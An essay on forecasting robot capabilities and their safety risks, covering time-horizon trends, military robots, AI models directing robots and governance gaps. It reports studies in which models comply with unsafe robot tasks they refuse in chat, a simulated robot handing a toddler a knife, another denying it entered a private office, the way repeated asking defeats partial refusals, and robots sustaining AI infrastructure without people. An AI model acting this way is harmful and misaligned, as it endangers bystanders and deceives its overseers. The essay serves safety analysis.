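Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a possible example of emergence in robots. Human video helped only after sufficiently varied pretraining. It then raised success at tidying a spice rack from 32 to 71 per cent, and at tidying a dresser from 25 to 50, in tests that counted only complete successes. Scores rose less on the other two tasks, which gave credit for individual objects, from 53 to 63 for clearing a table and from 57 to 78 for sorting eggs. The network's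 representations of people and robots grew more alike as the pretraining became more varied, so something was probably changing gradually before the benefit appeared. However, four tasks are too few to show whether a different measure would remove the threshold.

Failed attempts can also be informative. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a robot asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which researchers had collected no demonstrations, did part of the job but did not finish. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, so the main thing it lacked was apparently a plan. Counting only complete successes would score the unaided attempt as zero. Forecasters should use partial scores for early warning of a capability and complete successes to judge whether the robot is useful.

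### Task length as a yardstick

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's 50 per cent time horizon. This is the human working time required for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that the horizon for software tasks has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months since 2023.

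METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares models' time horizons in software with those in other fields. Horizons on programming, mathematics contests and science questions were mostly 50 to 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. On tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Tesla's driving software improved most slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months.

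For driving, METR started from the average distance between the moments when a driver took over, and converted it to time by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. If failures come at a constant average rate, the horizon for any success rate *s* is

time horizon = average time between failures × ln(1 ÷ *s*)

The multiplier is 0.69 for a 50 per cent chance of success and only 0.01 for a 99 per cent chance. A car that averages ten hours between failures therefore has a 50 per cent horizon of almost seven hours but a 99 per cent horizon of six minutes.

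The same formula helps to explain why the gap between demonstration and routine use varies so much. A machine that succeeds at an hour-long task half the time has to become 69 times better, or double about six times, to succeed 99 per cent of the time. This takes two years at one doubling every four months, and ten years at Tesla's pace. The calculation assumes that the trend continues and that failures remain random, but it gives a rough starting point for estimating the wait. METR (2026) points out that some software tasks also need success rates of 98 per cent or more before automating them is worthwhile.

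The driving data is imperfect because it comes from surveys and apps, and drivers may turn the software on only when they expect it to cope. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but could not include it because Waymo does not publish the necessary figures. The software trend is also imperfect. *How to game the METR plot* says that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that covered most of the progress in 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

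There are also reasons not to apply the software trend to robots. Developers can easily copy, reset and replay a software task, and a program can often check the result. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* argues that all of the conditions that have helped software agents are weaker for physical robots.

The nearest equivalent for robots is *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), in which Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, follows five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best policy completed at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in the year to August 2026, and then to 43 per cent in the next three months. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every model designed to control robots. But most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are still slow.

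How fast this progress looks depends on the measure. Playground also compares each policy with π0, and in November the best policy's odds of beating π0 were 104 to 1. If the ninefold rise in capability that the company reports for those three months refers to the same odds, they were about 11.5 to 1 in August. As a share of contests won, that is an increase from 92 to 99 per cent. Odds can keep rising indefinitely, while a win rate has little room left above 99 per cent. Neither measure shows when a robot will be useful in a home.

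### Trends, panels and forecasting sites

A forecast extrapolated from a trend depends on the period chosen. Playground's share of nearly solved tasks would reach about 51 per cent by November 2027 at the pace of the year to August. At the pace of the following three months, it would pass 100 per cent, which is impossible. Playground projects that, if the recent pace holds, the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, for about $12 each. This prediction is useful because anyone can check it, but it is based on only three months of progress. The acceleration also came from general-purpose models, so a trend fitted only to specialised robot models would have missed it.

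Expert panels can consider things that a trend leaves out, such as regulation, repair costs and whether anyone wants the machine. They can also be slow to notice a change. In a survey that ended in May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert answered 3.4 hours. A doubling time of seven months gives almost exactly that answer, while the more recent four months gives 6.4:

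1.5 × 2^(8.4 ÷ 7) = 3.4 hours

1.5 × 2^(8.4 ÷ 4) = 6.4 hours

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Asking a panel the same question repeatedly shows whether it is learning anything. Alexander calculated that the expected date for the median task moved back by three years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers. The expected dates for laundry and the 5 km race moved later by about as many years as had passed between the surveys.

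Prediction markets and forecasting sites update continuously and reward accuracy. Metaculus, where people stake their scores rather than money, gives more weight to forecasters with good records. But only 112 people forecast on its question about a cheap general-purpose robot, and a robot that few buyers find useful could meet the question's criteria. Such sites would be more helpful if their questions covered each of the four dates, required a minimum number of trials, and limited human help.

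Different methods suit forecasts of different milestones. Trends are most useful for forecasting laboratory results, where researchers repeat the same tests many times. The gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar settings is a better guide to success in new places than a benchmark score. Routine use depends on much more than ability, so a forecaster should start from the long time earlier machines took to reach routine use, and shorten the estimate only when robots at work need less human help. Holson's revised date for home robots fits this approach, since it is much earlier than his old one but still leaves years for making them reliable.

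## What does this mean for the safety risks of machines that act on their own?

A company that sells household robots needs them to work nearly every time, so it cares most about when they will be ready for routine use. Some dangers can arrive before then. A weapon that works one time in ten can still kill people, and new software can give a robot abilities that it lacked when it left the factory.

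Four physical capabilities matter most for safety, because each could replace people who now act as a check. Weapons that select their own targets remove the person who decides whether to attack. General-purpose AI models that can direct robots can act in the physical world without people to carry out their plans. Automated laboratories speed up dangerous research as well as useful research, and leave fewer technicians who might notice what an experiment is for. Robots that could build and maintain data centres, chip factories and power plants would let AI systems keep running without human cooperation.

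### Robots in war

After Ukrainian robots captured a Russian position in April 2026, RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) noted that people still steer most military ground robots remotely, by radio or through a fibre-optic cable. The robots' autonomous functions tend to be narrow, such as highlighting enemy positions for the operator. According to the commentary, ground robots are likely to matter most for now in support work, such as carrying supplies, evacuating the wounded and clearing mines.

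But jamming can cut a radio link and a blast can cut a cable, so armies have a strong reason to let the machine make more decisions itself. Autonomy has gone further in the air. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate of Ukrainian attack drones from 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. A person still normally chose the target. Flying skill does not prevent armies from removing that person, since an autonomous drone had beaten human racing champions by 2023.

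Humanoid soldiers have attracted more attention but produced fewer results. *March of the Machines* (Campbell, 2026), a Time magazine article, describes the Phantom MK-1, a humanoid that the San Francisco company Foundation is testing for military use. Two went to Ukraine in February, at first to support reconnaissance, according to *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company* (Levytska, 2026), which summarizes the Time article. In July, Foundation said that humanoids might become weapons by 2027 (Euronews, *When will humanoid robots go to war?*, 2026).

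The trial results were more modest than the forecast. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) reports that the robots did non-combat work, had short battery life and poor protection against damp and dust, and struggled with heavy loads. They also needed stronger joints and the ability to get up after a fall. Foundation's next model addresses some of these problems. The company says a human must make the final decision to use force, but it has not ruled out building armed versions if the US military asks. Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, expects cost to favour much simpler wheeled machines.

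The US Army is also experimenting with humanoid robots, on a small budget. It held a field evaluation in September 2026 and picked five winners (Militarnyi, *U.S. Army Selects Five Winners in Humanoid Robot Competition*, 2026). The largest prizes were $75,000 each, and follow-on contracts could total up to $1.25 million (U.S. Army, *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*). That would pay for prototypes but not for robots in large numbers. Autonomous resupply vehicles are closer to use. In August the Army chose six companies to build what it calls production-ready prototypes of vehicles that carry supplies and casualties (John, *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*, 2026).

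### AI models at the controls

Anthropic ran one of the few experiments that have tested the same physical task on successive AI models. In August 2025, it asked two teams of four employees, none of them roboticists, to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude, the company's AI model. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both teams finished. Most of its advantage came from connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors, which proved surprisingly hard. The team with Claude also told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds without noticing that the other team's table was less than five metres away, and the robot charged at the table.

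In 2025, Claude could not do these tasks alone because it got stuck at the connection stage. Ten months later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, worked without human help except to plug in the laptop and approve commands.

| Who did the work | Time for the four tasks that both human teams had finished |
|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
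| People with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball but pushed too clumsily to bring it back. The tasks it did so quickly were mostly ordinary programming, and the robot's own software handled the walking. Anthropic had not specifically tried to improve its models at robotics, so the gain came from general progress.

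The same unevenness appears in a test of leading models on a simulated humanoid. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice sessions, kept its notes and code, and then was tested on ten new scenes. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing packages. But the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

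### Does a refusal survive the move to a robot?

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that training still works when the same model controls a pair of robot arms. The researchers tried seven leading models on five unsafe tasks, including stabbing a baby doll and putting a pressurised can on a burner. The models refused 73 per cent of the time when a user asked for written instructions, but only 18 to 25 per cent of the time when they controlled a simulated robot.

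The team then ran 864 trials on real robot arms. Models that directed the position of the robot's hands refused 18 per cent of the time, and models that set the joint angles refused 41 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every written request, refused none of its trials on the real robot.

Misidentified objects explain part of this. Two models mistook the doll for a bag. But even when told what the objects were, the models controlling a simulated robot's hands accepted every instruction involving the can and two other easily overlooked hazards. The same models refused those instructions 82 per cent of the time when they only had to write a plan for a robot. Models also seldom reconsidered once they had started a task. Only 12 of the 214 refusals on the real robot came partway through a task, and in 11 of those the warning sign had been visible from the beginning.

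Anthropic's models show a similar gap. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. But in simulation, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs even though it knew or suspected it had.

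These percentages don't estimate how often robots will misbehave in ordinary use. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed their scenarios to provoke failures, and Sun and colleagues used only one wording per task. A third benchmark, *SayDo* (2026), covers eleven tasks on one simulated robot and treats differences between models as hypotheses until someone repeats the tests on a physical robot. The drop in refusals is still convincing, because Sun and colleagues kept the models and objects the same and found the drop in every model, with similar results in simulation and on real robot arms.

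Many critics underestimated how useful skill learned from text and images would be on robots. Judging a robot's safety by chat tests would be nearly the opposite mistake, because caution learned in chat has been less useful on robots than those tests would suggest.

### Laboratories and data centres

Laboratory work is better suited to automation than housework because the room stays the same, the equipment is standard, and an instrument can often measure whether an experiment worked. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 protein-making reactions. Ginkgo's automated laboratory carried them out, though people still prepared materials for the machines. The model used each round of results to plan the next, and cut the cost of making the protein by 40 per cent.

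Connecting a model to equipment is also becoming easier. In August, Anthropic announced a standard that lets AI models, including those from other companies, operate scientific and factory machines. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard*, notes that only a handful of companies have access so far. If such a standard spreads, it could remove the obstacle that took up so much of the teams' time in Project Fetch. It could also make oversight easier, because a laboratory could keep its safety checks and records in one place instead of setting them up separately for every instrument.

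There is much less evidence that robots could keep AI infrastructure running by themselves. Data centres depend on technicians to replace failed parts, and chip factories depend on engineers to install and repair their machines. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99 per cent of them right makes 100 mistakes a day. On a site without people, other robots would have to find and fix those mistakes and repair one another. Robots can't yet reliably load a dishwasher, so they are a long way from doing this, although a data centre designed for robots would be easier for them to maintain than a kitchen.

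### What do the rules cover?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that lists dangerous capabilities and what the company will do if a model reaches them. Between them, the 2025 versions cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and the automation of AI research. None sets a threshold for controlling robots or acting in the physical world.

The frameworks might still cover some physical risks indirectly, for example if a model could use an automated laboratory to make a weapon. Anthropic also argued in 2025 that it would need to watch for "abrupt improvement" in its models' use of hardware if they approached the company's threshold for automating AI research. That argument is a reason to monitor robotics, but it doesn't include a test result that would require action.

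The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, sorts risks from general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, with no separate category for robots. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" that applies well to robots. Governments that act early may choose unnecessary or ineffective measures, but if they wait for clear evidence, they may act too late.

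Robot safety standards, by contrast, start with injuries to individuals. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. It requires the hazards of each installation to be assessed and covers robots that share a space with workers. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers robots for personal care. A separate standard for machines that fall over when they lose power, ISO 25785-1, was still in preparation in 2025. These standards work best when engineers know what the robot will do. A robot that accepts any spoken instruction is harder to assess because engineers can't list every task it might be given.

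OpenAI's framework reserves the term "severe harm" for events such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, while a robot standard mainly addresses injuries from one machine, such as a worker's crushed hand. Neither was written for a single AI model controlling many thousands of robots, where one flaw could cause the same accident everywhere on the same day.

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in separate talks at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, but twelve years of talks have not produced a binding treaty on these weapons. The talks take place under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. An expert group there has worked on draft rules that would ban some systems and require human judgement and control over others, with a review conference due in November 2026. In November 2025, a committee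 of the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, voted 156 to 5 to press for completion of that work, with the United States and Russia among those opposed.

### Should preparation wait for a demonstration?

One argument from the record is that governments and companies should measure dangerous capabilities, and prepare for them, before anyone demonstrates them, because experts have so often misjudged learning. Project Fetch supports this. Anthropic warned of abrupt improvement in November 2025, and within seven months its newest model was doing alone in minutes what had taken people hours. Expert opinion can change quickly too. Rachman and colleagues quote Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, on when robots will be part of daily life. Three years ago he would have said "Probably not in my lifetime", and now he says five to ten years.

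But progress has also fallen short of predictions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues recall a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. Someone who prepared fully for every such forecast would have wasted a lot of money.

How much preparation the argument justifies depends on what the preparation costs. It is worthwhile if

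chance that it is needed × harm it would prevent > cost

A poor record of forecasting is a good argument for tests but a weak one for bans. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the early arrival of some capability would do $1 billion of harm and preparation would prevent a tenth of it, or $100 million. A $2 million testing programme is then worthwhile if the chance of early arrival is above 2 per cent, while a restriction that costs industry $50 million needs a chance above 50 per cent. After the errors about mathematics and learned walking, nobody should be 98 per cent sure that a physical capability will not come early, but the delays in driving and laundry make it equally hard to be confident that it will.

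The time needed to respond strengthens the case for preparing early. A company can run a new test within weeks, but a technical standard takes years and a treaty may take decades. If governments begin negotiating only after a capability appears, they will probably finish long after people have started using it.

### Factories as a warning

The opposing argument is that robots can't surprise anyone the way software can. Building them requires factories, motors, batteries and trained staff, and customers then test them for months. Outsiders can see much of this and respond in time.

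The argument fits humanoid soldiers well. Foundation's problems with batteries and weather became public, and the company cannot fix them until it produces a new model. Production will start in early 2027 at the earliest, and in October the company paid its staff late. The argument also fits robots that would run AI infrastructure. Those robots would be needed in enormous numbers, along with spare parts, and only tens of thousands of humanoids have shipped per year so far.

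The argument applies much less well to small drones. Hobbyists, farmers and film crews use many of the same motors and cameras as armies do, so it is hard to tell from a busy factory what its products are for. Armies may also accept less testing than a business would. Waymo spent years improving its cars before it offered driverless rides to the public. The U.S. Army's *G-TEAD USARPAC ACE 27-01* describes a programme in which equipment that does well in a demonstration stays with soldiers for further trials and then goes to an active combat zone for assessment. The Army aims to field the resulting equipment within 90 days of that assessment.

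This programme is for supplying troops, not for choosing targets. The Army announced it publicly, and the 90 days follow extensive earlier testing. Other programmes move more slowly. Twenty companies that the Army chose after a trial in October 2025 have until July 2027 to develop their autonomous systems with its units, according to the U.S. Army's *xTechOverwatch competition showcases autonomous capabilities*. Reliability testing therefore gives some warning of what the United States is doing, but it gives much less where a government keeps its trials secret or where the fighting itself serves as the test.

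### New software for old robots

The argument about factories is weakest for robots that people already own. A factory that makes 2,000 robots a month needs 20 months to make 40,000. But if 40,000 suitable robots are already at work and connected to the internet, their manufacturer could send all of them a new policy within days, without putting up a building that could be photographed or ordering more motors.

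Ordinary products already change in this way. For example, a software release gave Boston Dynamics' Spot its learned walking policy. The speed tests on Spot also showed that standard software can leave much of a robot's ability unused.

General-purpose models can increase the range of tasks a robot can do as well as its speed. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested two OpenAI models on the same set of simulated manipulation tasks. The older one, GPT-5.5, succeeded 0.9 per cent of the time and would have ranked 33rd out of 43 systems. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 22.5 per cent of the time and came first, ahead of every policy trained specifically for robots. Only the model changed, so counting robots would not have revealed the improvement.

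A model does not have to stay connected to a robot to direct what it does. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports a November 2026 experiment in which Claude wrote programs for a two-armed robot and then took no part in running them. The programs succeeded in 92 per cent of trials on eight tasks. The company that provides a model can watch how people use it and refuse some requests, but it can't see what a finished program later does on somebody else's robot.

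A software update can't lengthen a robot's arm, enlarge its battery or add a missing camera. Rachman and colleagues estimate that around 5 million industrial robots are in use, but most do one repetitive job, and new software would not let a welding arm leave its work cell. GPT-6 Astra also did worse than the best specialised policy at precise work, succeeding 4 per cent of the time against 17 per cent. The robots most open to a sudden change have cameras, general-purpose hands or legs, and a connection through which someone can replace their software. They include humanoids, four-legged robots and many drones.

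Researchers can measure this exposure before an update arrives. They can take a common robot, run the best available software on it in a laboratory, and compare the result with what the robot does as sold:

unused ability = best result on the same hardware − result with the standard software

A large difference means a big improvement could reach customers without new hardware. The result is a lower limit, since next year's software may be better. Developers could run such tests on a few widely sold robots before releasing each major model, as they already test whether models can help with cyberattacks. The tests should include harmful instructions, because Sun and colleagues found that a model's behaviour in chat is a poor guide to how it will act when it controls a robot.

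The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, treats some digital changes to a machine as "substantial modifications". Whoever makes such a change takes on the duties of a manufacturer, including a new safety assessment. But the definition covers only changes that the manufacturer did not plan and that create a new hazard or increase a risk. The rule would be less useful against an update that the manufacturer had planned but assessed too optimistically.

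### When one success is enough

Low reliability protects people from some of these risks more than others. A robot that completes a chore one time in ten is worthless to a household, which has to deal with nine failures for every success. Someone who wants to do damage may care only about the success. The arithmetic is the same as for Holson's medals, which took only one good video. If each of *n* independent attempts has a chance *p* of working, then

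chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. Cheap machines make repeated attempts affordable, and a distant operator runs little personal risk when an attempt fails.

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards that work most of the time. If a model refuses a harmful request 90 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent, a person who asks ten times has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

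The formula can overestimate the danger, because real attempts are rarely independent. A flaw that stops one machine may stop all the others of the same type, a failed attempt may alert the people it threatens, and a company can block a user who keeps asking. The last two protections depend on somebody noticing the failures and responding, so they are much more effective where there are logs, guards or inspectors.

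Accidents are different again, because the failures themselves do the harm. A care robot that hands out the right medicine 99 times in 100 would be dangerous in a hospital, even if it looked impressive in a demonstration. Commercial pressure helps, because hospitals and insurers have good reasons to insist on reliability before they buy.

| Capability | Is occasional success enough to do serious harm? | How much warning would factories give? |
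|---|---|---|
| Weapons that select targets | Yes | Little for small drones, more for humanoids |
| AI models that direct robots | Often | Little, if the robots are already in use |
| Automated laboratories | Sometimes, since one dangerous result may be enough | Some, through sales of specialised equipment |
| Robots that maintain AI infrastructure | No, because the work must continue for months | A lot |

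Low reliability is the best protection against robots that could keep AI infrastructure running without people, because a data centre that loses power once a month is of little use. It offers the least protection against cheap armed drones, which can be worth launching even if they fail most of the time.
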